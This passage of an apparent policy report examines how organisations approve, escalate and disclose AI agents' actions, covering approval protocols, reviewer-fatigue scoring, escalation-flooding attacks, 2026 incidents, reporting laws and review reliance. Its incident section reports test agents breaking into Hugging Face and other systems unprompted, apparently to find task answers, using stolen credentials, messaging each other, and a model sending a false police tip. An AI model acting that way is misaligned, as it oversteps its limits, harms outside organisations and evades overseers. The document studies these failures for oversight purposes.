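CIBA handles silence well for this purpose, because it issues no token if the manager doesn't answer. It also lets the buyer's own systems establish who the manager is, which elicitation can't do. But the request goes to one person, with no substitutes listed. The manager can only agree or refuse, and the message is too short to carry the evidence. More importantly, the supplier must register with the buyer's identity provider beforehand, so CIBA suits companies with an existing relationship better than strangers.

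Of the three, CIBA has the best evidence of use. Banks have used it for customer approvals, and the identity company Auth0 offers it so that AI agents can ask their users for permission. In both cases, though, a company is asking its own customer, which is simpler than asking a manager at another company to agree to something on her employer's behalf.

### The same word can mean different things

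Even if the buyer and supplier adopt one of these formats and every message arrives intact, they can still disagree about what a message commits them to. When the buyer's agent reports that an order is "authorised", the buyer may mean that the agent was allowed to negotiate it, while the supplier may think the buyer has agreed to pay.

Approval means something different in each of the three proposals. In HEM, "approve" means a person has reviewed the action and considers it appropriate. The software then checks the company's policy, and if the policy forbids the action, Sato requires the policy to override the approval. A supplier that shipped as soon as it saw "approve" could be sending goods for an order that the buyer's software was about to block. In CHAP, an approval is a reviewer's decision on a particular piece of work, such as a draft order. In CIBA, it means a person has given a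 system the access it requested. None of these approvals necessarily means the buyer has accepted a contract.

Confidence scores cause the same problem. HEM and CHAP messages can both include an agent's confidence, but CHAP does not claim that the scores are comparable between models. If the buyer's agent reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a supplier that relies on the score will ask too few questions.

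Shared tests can confirm that two programs produce and accept the same messages, but not that two sales departments attach the same obligations to them. A message leaves less room for error if it states the effect, such as "Do not ship order 4417 until you receive a second message from us", instead of a status, such as "authorisation pending". Companies under common rules can also agree on meanings in advance, but agents in an open environment may meet a counterparty only once.

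### Approval by habit

Even a clear request can reach someone who approves everything without real review. CHAP explicitly excludes this problem from what it can defend against, because it records a careless approval as completely as a careful one. Sato warns that such a reviewer does not provide the effective oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

The June revision of HEM tries to detect when a reviewer is approving requests too quickly. In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the reviewer's time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3. The software then blocks further approvals from that reviewer for 30 minutes.

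To decide when to do this, it calculates a readiness score between 0 and 1 from five measures on the same scale. The default weights are 0.25 for response speed, 0.15 for signs of emotional strain, and 0.20 each for the variety of decisions, the length of the session, and how often the person gives written reasons where HEM recommends them. A score below 0.40 triggers the break if there is also a warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each.

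Suppose the procurement manager approves ten orders in a row early in the morning, taking two seconds over each and giving no reasons. She scores 0 on the first three measures and 1 on the last two, which gives 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the software blocks her. If she pastes the same stock reason into every approval, she gains 0.20 and scores 0.55, which lets her carry on although she is reading no more carefully. The software can't catch this because HEM forbids it from judging the quality of a reason. Sato describes the default thresholds as calibrated for general business use but gives no test results.

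The supplier knows less than the buyer's software about how carefully the manager reviewed the order. It receives the same valid approval whether she spent ten minutes on it or two seconds. It couldn't easily check later, because HEM normally requires the buyer to delete the data behind the scores at the end of the day. Signatures that outsiders can verify would prove who approved the order, but not that she had read it.

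Reducing the number of requests is probably a better first step than changing the reviewer. A company that sends its managers 47 requests in 90 minutes has likely set its threshold too low. Raising the threshold or grouping similar orders into one decision would give managers more time for each decision, but grouping also makes it easier to miss a bad order.

### Requests sent to paralyse a system

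Any format that makes organisations stop and wait also gives attackers a way to stop them. Sato recognises that anyone who can trigger an escalation in HEM can freeze the affected record until the escalation ends. HEM therefore requires a limit on how many escalations a single agent session can start.

This works less well between companies. Suppose a competitor tries to disrupt the supplier by sending 50 agents, each posing as a different buyer. Each agrees to buy $30,000 of servers and asks for a 24-hour hold while its manager decides. If the supplier accepts every request, $1.5 million of stock is unavailable for a day, and the attacker has paid nothing. A limit on requests per session doesn't help, because each agent has made only one.

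The supplier could cap the total value it holds for customers it doesn't know, offer them shorter holds, or ask for a deposit. These measures also make things harder for an honest new customer whose manager is temporarily unavailable.

An attacker can exploit the protection against tired reviewers by flooding the procurement manager with trivial requests until the software forces her to take a break, just when a real request needs her answer. Sato has two defences against this. Companies that use the feature must name a second person who can decide during the break. And if more than 40% of the requests that caused the low score came from one agent session in the previous 15 minutes, the software raises an alarm about a possible attack instead of imposing the break.

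The second defence conflicts with Sato's own example. One purchasing agent sent all 47 requests, so if it sent them in a single session, the software would probably classify them as a possible attack and let the exhausted reviewer keep approving requests.

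## Notifying the other organisation: the agent incidents of 2026

An escalation message is useful only if the sender knows that something has gone wrong and whom to tell. Several developers struggled with this in 2026, after agents they were training or testing entered other organisations' systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, of agents taking unauthorised actions. About half of the incidents affected someone outside the company.

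### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber security tasks broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to those tasks, which nobody had instructed them to do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of who knew what, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the company's early view.

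| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Does not notice the attack | Detects the attack and stops it |
| 16–17 July | Learns of the attack and asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Announces the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about its own research systems and investigates | Still does not know who was responsible |
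| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | Says that it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its notice, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to earlier that week. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. On either account, detection took about two days at most. But Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the agents or who was running them. It reported the attack to law enforcement anyway, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

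OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but it didn't connect them with the attack for another week. It first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had found one of OpenAI's server names and an outside storage account the agents had used during its own investigation, and the two companies established the connection by comparing evidence.

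Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters report, also dates the first conversation about OpenAI's role to around 20 July, but says OpenAI staff had found evidence in their logs the weekend before. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

Safeguards at other companies made Hugging Face's investigation harder. Its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The work was urgent, but it was subject to other companies' thresholds, and Hugging Face apparently had no quick way to ask a person for an exception. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams.

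### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

Before the July attack, OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 26 May, 46 days before the attack, agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the attack.

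On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber security test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to open a security incident and take the affected system offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July alert were not aware of the agents' message board or its significance. The information had reached some OpenAI staff, but not the people with authority to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

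OpenAI did notify one outside company quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage, it told the software company JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product that the agents had exploited. Security teams have long had routines for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. But as Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no flaw to patch and so nothing to report through those routines.

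OpenAI found that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a vendor claims that OpenAI first classified one incident as misalignment, so outsiders learned of it only when researchers published their findings. If that is correct, how a company classifies an incident can determine whether outsiders hear about it.

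OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, how severe each is and which teams must respond. It will also specify who may pause an activity or have affected parties notified. This would address the failure of 27 June, when staff knew about unusual activity but let it continue.

Outside investigators checked only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the early warnings and everything between the end of the attack and the notice to Hugging Face, so OpenAI is the main source on what it knew in those weeks. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies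 to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the attack, and that it would continue to notify the owners of those services. The account holders may depend on the services to pass on the warning.

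### How long other organisations waited

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that administers the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and more than seven weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, including one at a security vendor. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests had left the machines connected to the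 internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

TechRadar's article reports that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and this went unnoticed for 72 days.

| Incident | Time for the developer to detect it | Time from detection to notice | Total time |
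|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Not separated | Not separated | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Not separated | Not separated | At least 91 days from the earliest breach to the public announcement |
| Google's Gemini | Not separated | Not separated | About 4 months to Google's confirmation |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Not given | At least 72 days |

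For Hugging Face, the delay is counted from the break-in on 11 July, and detection means the day OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents. Almost all the delay came before detection, so a stricter duty to notify would have saved very little time. Better monitoring could have saved more than a week. The 84 days in the Medicare case don't show which remedy would have helped, because OpenAI may have found the breach late or waited to report it. Anthropic's and Google's totals end with public statements, and either company may have told the affected organisations privately before that.

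A late notice can also prevent the victim from investigating. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to a TechRadar article. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left to save its logs from 18 June. An organisation that learned of a breach after four months would already have lost the relevant logs.

Manifold, a security company, has compiled the broadest statistics on disclosure. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold's ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents as of 30 October in which an agent took harmful actions its operator did not intend. The incidents happened between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

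The median includes delays in both detection and reporting, and it measures the time to disclosure rather than the time until the victim found out. It also excludes undisclosed incidents. An incident from 1 September could appear in the ledger on 30 October only if someone had disclosed it within 59 days, so recent incidents that take longer to disclose are missing. The true median is probably longer if most of the missing incidents are eventually disclosed.

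Manifold also has a commercial interest in the subject. It announced in March that it had raised $8 million to develop software that monitors agents (Manifold, 2026), and companies are more likely to buy such software if they think existing monitoring and disclosure are poor. Its figures are useful as a count of public cases, but they are weak evidence of how common such incidents are. The TechRadar article, whose author also works for a security vendor, gives a count of over 80, despite covering a shorter period and only four developers.

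### Who the reporting channels cover

On 16 October, three US agencies (the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or safeguards for human oversight. They call an event a near miss if it came close to this or presented an imminent risk of it. According to The National Law Review, the definition covers unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as well as break-ins. It excludes actions that an attacker caused by feeding the agent hidden instructions or tampering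 with the model beforehand.

If the buyer's purchasing agent breaks into the supplier's records to find the supplier's lowest price, and nobody told it to, that is a control incident. The same break-in is not a control incident if the agent was following instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice, because the agencies treat the action as instructed. The supplier suffers the same break-in either way and can't tell from its own logs which case it is. Ordinary cyber security rules may still require a report in the second case, but the supplier can't rely on the definition of a control incident to work out what the buyer should tell it.

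The practices call on the developer to notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. Those notified would include the services whose accounts the agents used to reach Hugging Face. The practices also call on the developer to meet its legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with the government.

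A TechRadar article criticises the document for addressing mainly AI developers, although many victims don't run agents. For example, the agencies tell a developer to revoke the stolen credentials it controls, but only the victim can revoke the rest. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans further work, with no deadline, on sharing information about AI incidents.

On 4 August, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 technology organisations, published plans for an industry reporting channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The draft principles include timely notice to any affected organisation and bar any single vendor from controlling the findings. Infosecurity Magazine describes the aim as shared learning instead of blame or enforcement, which could encourage companies to report near misses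 they would otherwise keep to themselves. But a company that expects to be sued may still prefer to say nothing, and the proposal gives victims no way to compel disclosure.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a narrower arrangement, in which its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A warning from one member could help another recognise the same behaviour in its own agents. But the members are large AI companies, so a government agency or small business whose systems an agent had entered would learn of the incident only if a member told it separately.

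The law sets firmer deadlines, but the reports go to governments. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, which probably delays the practical effect of Article 73 too. Under a separate, voluntary code, developers of the most capable models should report a serious cyber security breach to the EU's AI Office within five days.

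California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger to life, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Time limit | Includes affected outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | Affected parties and the federal government | Voluntary | Yes |
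| SAFE, as drafted | The exchange and affected organisations | "Timely", voluntary | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | No |

These AI laws therefore require a developer to tell only a government, and every channel that includes affected outsiders is voluntary. The government could pass the warning on, and other laws may help some victims. Data protection law, for example, can require notice to people whose personal data has leaked. But the AI laws give an organisation like Hugging Face no general right to hear from the developer.

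The attack on Hugging Face might not have triggered these reporting duties. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents stole credentials and copied private code without injuring anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack.

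Legal deadlines also start only once the developer knows about the incident. Even if a 72-hour limit had applied to the false police tip, it would have started on day 72 and let Anthropic wait until day 75. The limit may also be too long in a fast attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates about 7,700 of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions to 11 July alone. If OpenAI had detected the break-in immediately and taken three days to report it, its warning would have arrived after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

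*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the EU's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to one another, a problem no single company could have seen in full. The Hugging Face incident is a weaker example of this difficulty. About 1,200 agents shared the message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), but they all belonged to OpenAI.

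Their other criticism applies better to the Hugging Face incident. The draft gives users, researchers and other third parties no structured way to report an incident. A victim often notices a problem before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, and may have to report it before anyone knows whose agent was responsible. California at least requires its emergency office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

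### A directory of people to call

Universities and research laboratories faced a similar problem with shared logins. Suppose a physicist uses her university account to log in to a telescope archive in another country. If a thief steals her password, the archive's staff may notice strange downloads first, but only the university can lock the account. Each institution needs to reach the other's security staff quickly, though the two may never have dealt with each other.

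REFEDS, a group that represents research and education identity federations, publishes a set of common rules for this called Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity. A member asserts that it:

- protects its systems, fixes known flaws and can suspend a user's access;
- has a security contact, responds to other members in a timely manner and respects limits on sharing what they tell it;
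- keeps logs that help trace who did what; and
- has rules of acceptable use that it makes its users aware of.

The second version, from 2022, also requires a member to notify other members when its investigation suggests they are involved, even if no one has yet proved who was responsible. OpenAI gave this kind of notice on 20 July, when it messaged Hugging Face to ask about stolen credentials before either company had confirmed the connection.

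Members find each other through metadata, the technical records that let one organisation's login system recognise another's. Each record lists the member's security contact and whether the member has adopted Sirtfi. National federations exchange these records through eduGAIN, an international service, so the telescope archive can look up the university's contact without knowing anyone there. No central body has to receive the warning first or decide how the university must respond.

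This directory could have helped Hugging Face more than OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of finding the credentials, so the directory would have saved it little time. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of one of OpenAI's servers. If Hugging Face had recognised the name by 13 July and known whom to call, the two companies might have shared what they knew up to a week earlier. The time saved would depend on when Hugging Face found the name. An agent that hides by using other people's accounts may also leave no such clue.

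Sirtfi also relies heavily on its members' honesty, because they assess themselves. It doesn't define "timely" as a number of hours. InCommon, the American federation, has organised exercises in which volunteers work through a simulated incident. These give members practice in finding and contacting each other, but volunteers in a drill are more likely to answer than a contact who receives an unexpected message on a Saturday night.

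The duties in Sirtfi apply between members, but many victims of the 2026 incidents had no reason to join a group for AI developers. An agent could enter Services Australia's portal whether or not Services Australia ran agents itself. A similar arrangement for AI would therefore need a public directory of developers' security contacts and a duty to warn any affected organisation, including non-members.

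## Accepting another organisation's approval

After a warning, someone still has to decide what to do. When an action affects several organisations, each can insist on its own review, or some can accept another's instead. Accepting another organisation's review, known as reliance, saves work but exposes the relying organisation to the reviewer's mistakes.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose three organisations review the same request from an agent. Each wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of sound ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

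| The agent may proceed if | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approves | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| All three approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If three reviewers each judge a request independently, each may wrongly approve a harmful request or wrongly refuse an acceptable one 10% of the time. When one approval is enough, a harmful request gets through if at least one reviewer is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. When all three must approve, it gets through only if all three are wrong, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. When two must approve, it gets through 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. An acceptable request is wrongly refused 0.1% of the time when one approval is enough, 2.8% when two are needed and 27.1% when all three are needed.

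The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, requiring all three approvals instead of two out of three stops 1.35 more harmful requests on average but refuses about 231 more sound ones. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if approving a harmful request does more than about 171 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. That will rarely be true for ordinary purchases, but it could easily be true for publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

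Extra reviewers help less when they make the same errors. Suppose that half the time all three rely on the same risk score and reach the same answer, right or wrong. Wrong approvals then rise from 2.8% to 6.4% under the two-out-of-three rule, and from 0.1% to about 5% when all must approve. A fourth reviewer who used the same score would barely lower that 5% figure. An organisation relying on multiple reviews therefore has to check what the reviewers looked at, as well as how many there were.

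### One study, 43 ethics reviews

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) describe taking one observational study to 43 primary care clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, a simpler procedure for low-risk research that doesn't need a full board meeting.

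| What the site decided | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify | 1 |
| Gave it expedited review | 10 |
| Required full review | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. Sites took between 52 and 798 days to approve the study, with a median of 286.

Participants got little extra protection for this effort. About 76% of sites demanded at least one resubmission, but only 12% required any change to the substance or procedures of the study. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form. Twenty-three sites insisted on sections that didn't apply. Twelve asked for provisions that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two of them refused to drop the request.

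Every board saw the same study, so the differences came from the boards and their rules. Green and colleagues were also the applicants, so they may have judged some requests harshly, but the counts of decisions and days don't depend on their opinion. An error rate like the 10% above can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody established the right answer for every request.

A smaller example suggests that boards are not always the main cause of delay. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a quality improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Local researchers took 45 days to submit the study, and the boards then took 14 days on average to approve it.

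### Letting one board review for everyone

Green and colleagues suggested central review with a right for each site to opt out, among other remedies. American institutions have since built a national system for sharing reviews. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes the system's agreement as a treaty among the signatories, with no lead institution. Each institution signs once and then decides for each study whether to use the agreement. If it does, one board reviews the study for all the institutions that choose to rely on that board, and their lawyers don't have to negotiate a new contract.

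To join, an institution that does research must have given the federal government an assurance that it will protect research participants. It must also name a contact person and have assessed, or begun to assess, the quality of its protection programme within the previous five years. The assessment is required of any institution with its own board, even if it only plans to rely on others, because it might later review for them.

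The reviewing board oversees the study from start to finish, including changes, complaints and injuries. Relying institutions must tell it about state laws, local policies and researchers' conflicts of interest. The board can add stricter conditions to a relying institution's plan for managing a conflict, but it can't rewrite the plan without the institution's agreement. If the board intends to report a problem to a regulator, it normally gives the institution at least five business days to comment on the draft. The board doesn't have to accept the comments, but the institution may send its own report.

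A relying institution gives up the review but remains responsible for the people in the study. Its rules may also differ from those of the reviewing institution. One may require a child's own agreement from the age of 12 and the other from 13, or they may set different deadlines for reporting a problem. Cobb and colleagues, some of whom run the system, acknowledge that researchers who follow the reviewing board's rules may break their own employer's.

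Reliance also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose each of 43 boards has a 10% chance of approving a harmful study. If the boards review the study separately and independently, an average of 4.3 sites will run it, and at least one almost certainly will. If all 43 rely on one board with the same error rate, the average is still 4.3, but there is a 90% chance that no site runs the study and a 10% chance that all of them do. Reliance reduces total harm only if the shared board is better than the boards it replaces. It might be better, because it can spend far more than 109 hours on a study and still save everyone work.

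More than 580 institutions had joined by May 2019, and *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports over 1,080 signatories by March 2023. Federal requirements gave institutions a reason to join whether or not they liked the idea. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, announced in 2016 that most of the multisite studies it pays for must use a single review board, effective January 2018. The federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, then adopted a similar requirement. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* lists two exceptions: when the law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, and when the federal agency behind the study decides that a single review isn't appropriate.

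The Food and Drug Administration proposed its own requirement that institutions rely on a single review in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). As of February 2026, its existing rule, *Cooperative research* (1981), still allowed such reliance but did not require it. SMART IRB therefore shows that institutions can share reviews without a lead institution, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have done so without pressure from a funder.

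### Whether single review saved time

*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a case in which the first hospital waited 11 months for approval under a reliance arrangement, while later hospitals waited about one month each. It also cites an analysis of industry-sponsored trials in which boards that reviewed for several institutions took 20% as long as local boards.

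Other evidence is less favourable. A European study of brain injury needed approval from 66 boards. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that central approval took a median of 138 days and local approval 50. Part of the difference came from countries that required both. Where hospitals needed extensive local review as well as central approval, the median was 189 days, compared with 98 where central approval covered the whole country. Even 98 days is longer than the median for local approval, although a single central approval can let many hospitals start.

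Institutions can also repeat the work they are supposed to hand over. In the trial described in *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic*, some carried out their own detailed review before ceding the study to the University of Pittsburgh. Single-board approval delayed the planned start by two months. After ceding the review, one institution asked for a change, which delayed recruitment there by another seven weeks.

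Setting up the arrangement takes time too. *Ten years of Central IRB review* reports that when StrokeNet, a network for stroke trials, created a central board in 2014, its 25 regional centres took a median of 30 days to complete the reliance agreement, which they could then reuse for later studies. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Trial Innovation Network has supported over 70 studies through more than 800 reliance arrangements. That is about 11 per study, and a missing form in any of them can cause a delay. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* argues that a mandate and a common agreement are necessary but not enough without shared tools and procedures.

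Researchers still disagree about how much, if at all, ethics review delays trials. One critic sees no evidence of delay. In reply, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites, among other work, a large study in which the median time from the first planning call to central approval was 216 days. But that period probably includes preparing the application as well as reviewing it.

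These are mostly single cases and retrospective comparisons, so they can't establish how much time reliance saves. But reliance saves labour more consistently than it brings forward the starting date. A simple explanation that fits the evidence is that local boards can work in parallel, so the first site may open while the slowest board is still deliberating, whereas under single review every site waits for the same board.

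### How EU countries accept each other's medicines

The EU's system for medicines gives organisations more ways to resolve a disagreement. A company that wants to sell a medicine in several member states can ask one of them to lead. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, if the lead state has already authorised the medicine, it has 90 days to prepare or update an assessment report. The other states where the company has applied then have 90 days to accept the report. If no member state has authorised the medicine, the lead state drafts a report for the others before any state approves the medicine.

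A state that merely would have written a different report can't refuse. It may object only on the ground of a potential serious risk to public health, and it must give detailed reasons. The dispute then goes through these stages:

1. A coordination group of all the member states has 60 days to reach agreement.
2. If it fails, the matter goes to the human medicines committee of the European Medicines Agency, which normally has another 60 days to give an opinion.
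3. The European Commission makes a decision that binds the lead state and every other state concerned.

States that accepted the report don't have to wait. If the company asks, they can authorise the medicine while the others argue.

The narrow ground for objection prevents the veto problem that arises when everyone must approve. If 26 states each independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a sound medicine for any reason, at least one would object 74% of the time. If the narrower ground cut each state's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one objection would fall to about 5%. In practice, few applications reach the coordination group, and fewer still go on to the central committee.

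A low rate of disputes doesn't prove that the assessments are right. States settle many differences over the wording of a medicine's instructions before the 90 days run out, and a state with a reasonable but less serious concern has no grounds to object. The prospect of a binding decision also gives both sides a reason to compromise. SMART IRB has no process for making a binding decision when two institutions can't agree on who should review a study.

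The most useful feature of the EU's system for AI agents may be its default, which sends a deadlock between medicines regulators to somebody who can resolve it. The buyer and supplier in the server purchase had only two conflicting timeout rules. But the EU's system depends on a legislature that could impose it and a Commission that can end a dispute. Companies could copy the narrow ground for objecting and the negotiation period by contract, but they would have to appoint an arbitrator for the last stage.

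### When the reviewer is weak

The EU also lets private companies certify many medical devices. National authorities appoint these certifiers, known as notified bodies, and a manufacturer chooses one and pays it. A certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and obtained its certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. During those years it never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in 2010. By then hundreds of thousands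 of women around the world had received the implants.

The certificate was genuine, and checking it would have confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It reassured regulators, surgeons and patients about what was inside the implants on sale, which the certifier's inspections weren't designed to check. As more countries relied on the certificate, more patients were exposed without any additional inspection.

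In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally obliged notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's medical device regulation, adopted the same year, requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years. This addresses the weakness that PIP exploited, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, so approval shopping remains possible.

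SMART IRB's entry conditions partly protect against weak reviewers, because they require an institution to examine its own performance before others rely on it. But an institution can meet the condition with a self-assessment, and TÜV Rheinland would presumably have assessed itself favourably.

### Receipts that outsiders can check

It can be hard to establish even that a person approved an AI agent's action. The buyer's agent may claim that the procurement manager consented, but the record is in the buyer's database, which the supplier can't inspect. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that the supplier could check for itself.

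To create the receipt for the server purchase, the buyer's software would record the exact order and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any detail changes. It adds the version of the buyer's policy, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The manager's phone displays the order, and she gives her fingerprint or PIN to sign it with a key that never leaves the phone. Her signature covers only that order, so the agent can't reuse it for another order or raise the price afterwards. The receipt contains the order, the signature and evidence that a tamper-evident log recorded them. The supplier can verify the receipt without contacting the buyer if it already has the public keys it needs to trust.

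A policy can require several people to sign, and whoever proposes an action can't approve it. If the manager refuses, she signs the refusal, which permanently ends that request. The receipt may also give the reason for escalating, such as the size of the order or the agent's uncertainty, but Schrock treats this as an unverified claim.

The receipt prevents a mistake only if something checks it before the action is carried out. In Schrock's strongest version, the system that carries out the action blocks it unless there is valid approval. If the supplier's warehouse had worked this way, the servers would not have left at 1 p.m., but only the supplier could choose this version. In the weakest version, the action goes ahead even without valid approval, and the receipts are used only for later audits.

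A valid receipt proves that a particular key signed the order, but the supplier depends on the buyer's directory to know that the key belongs to the procurement manager. If the buyer revokes the key after the approval, an offline check won't show the revocation. The receipt also doesn't rule out collusion between two managers.

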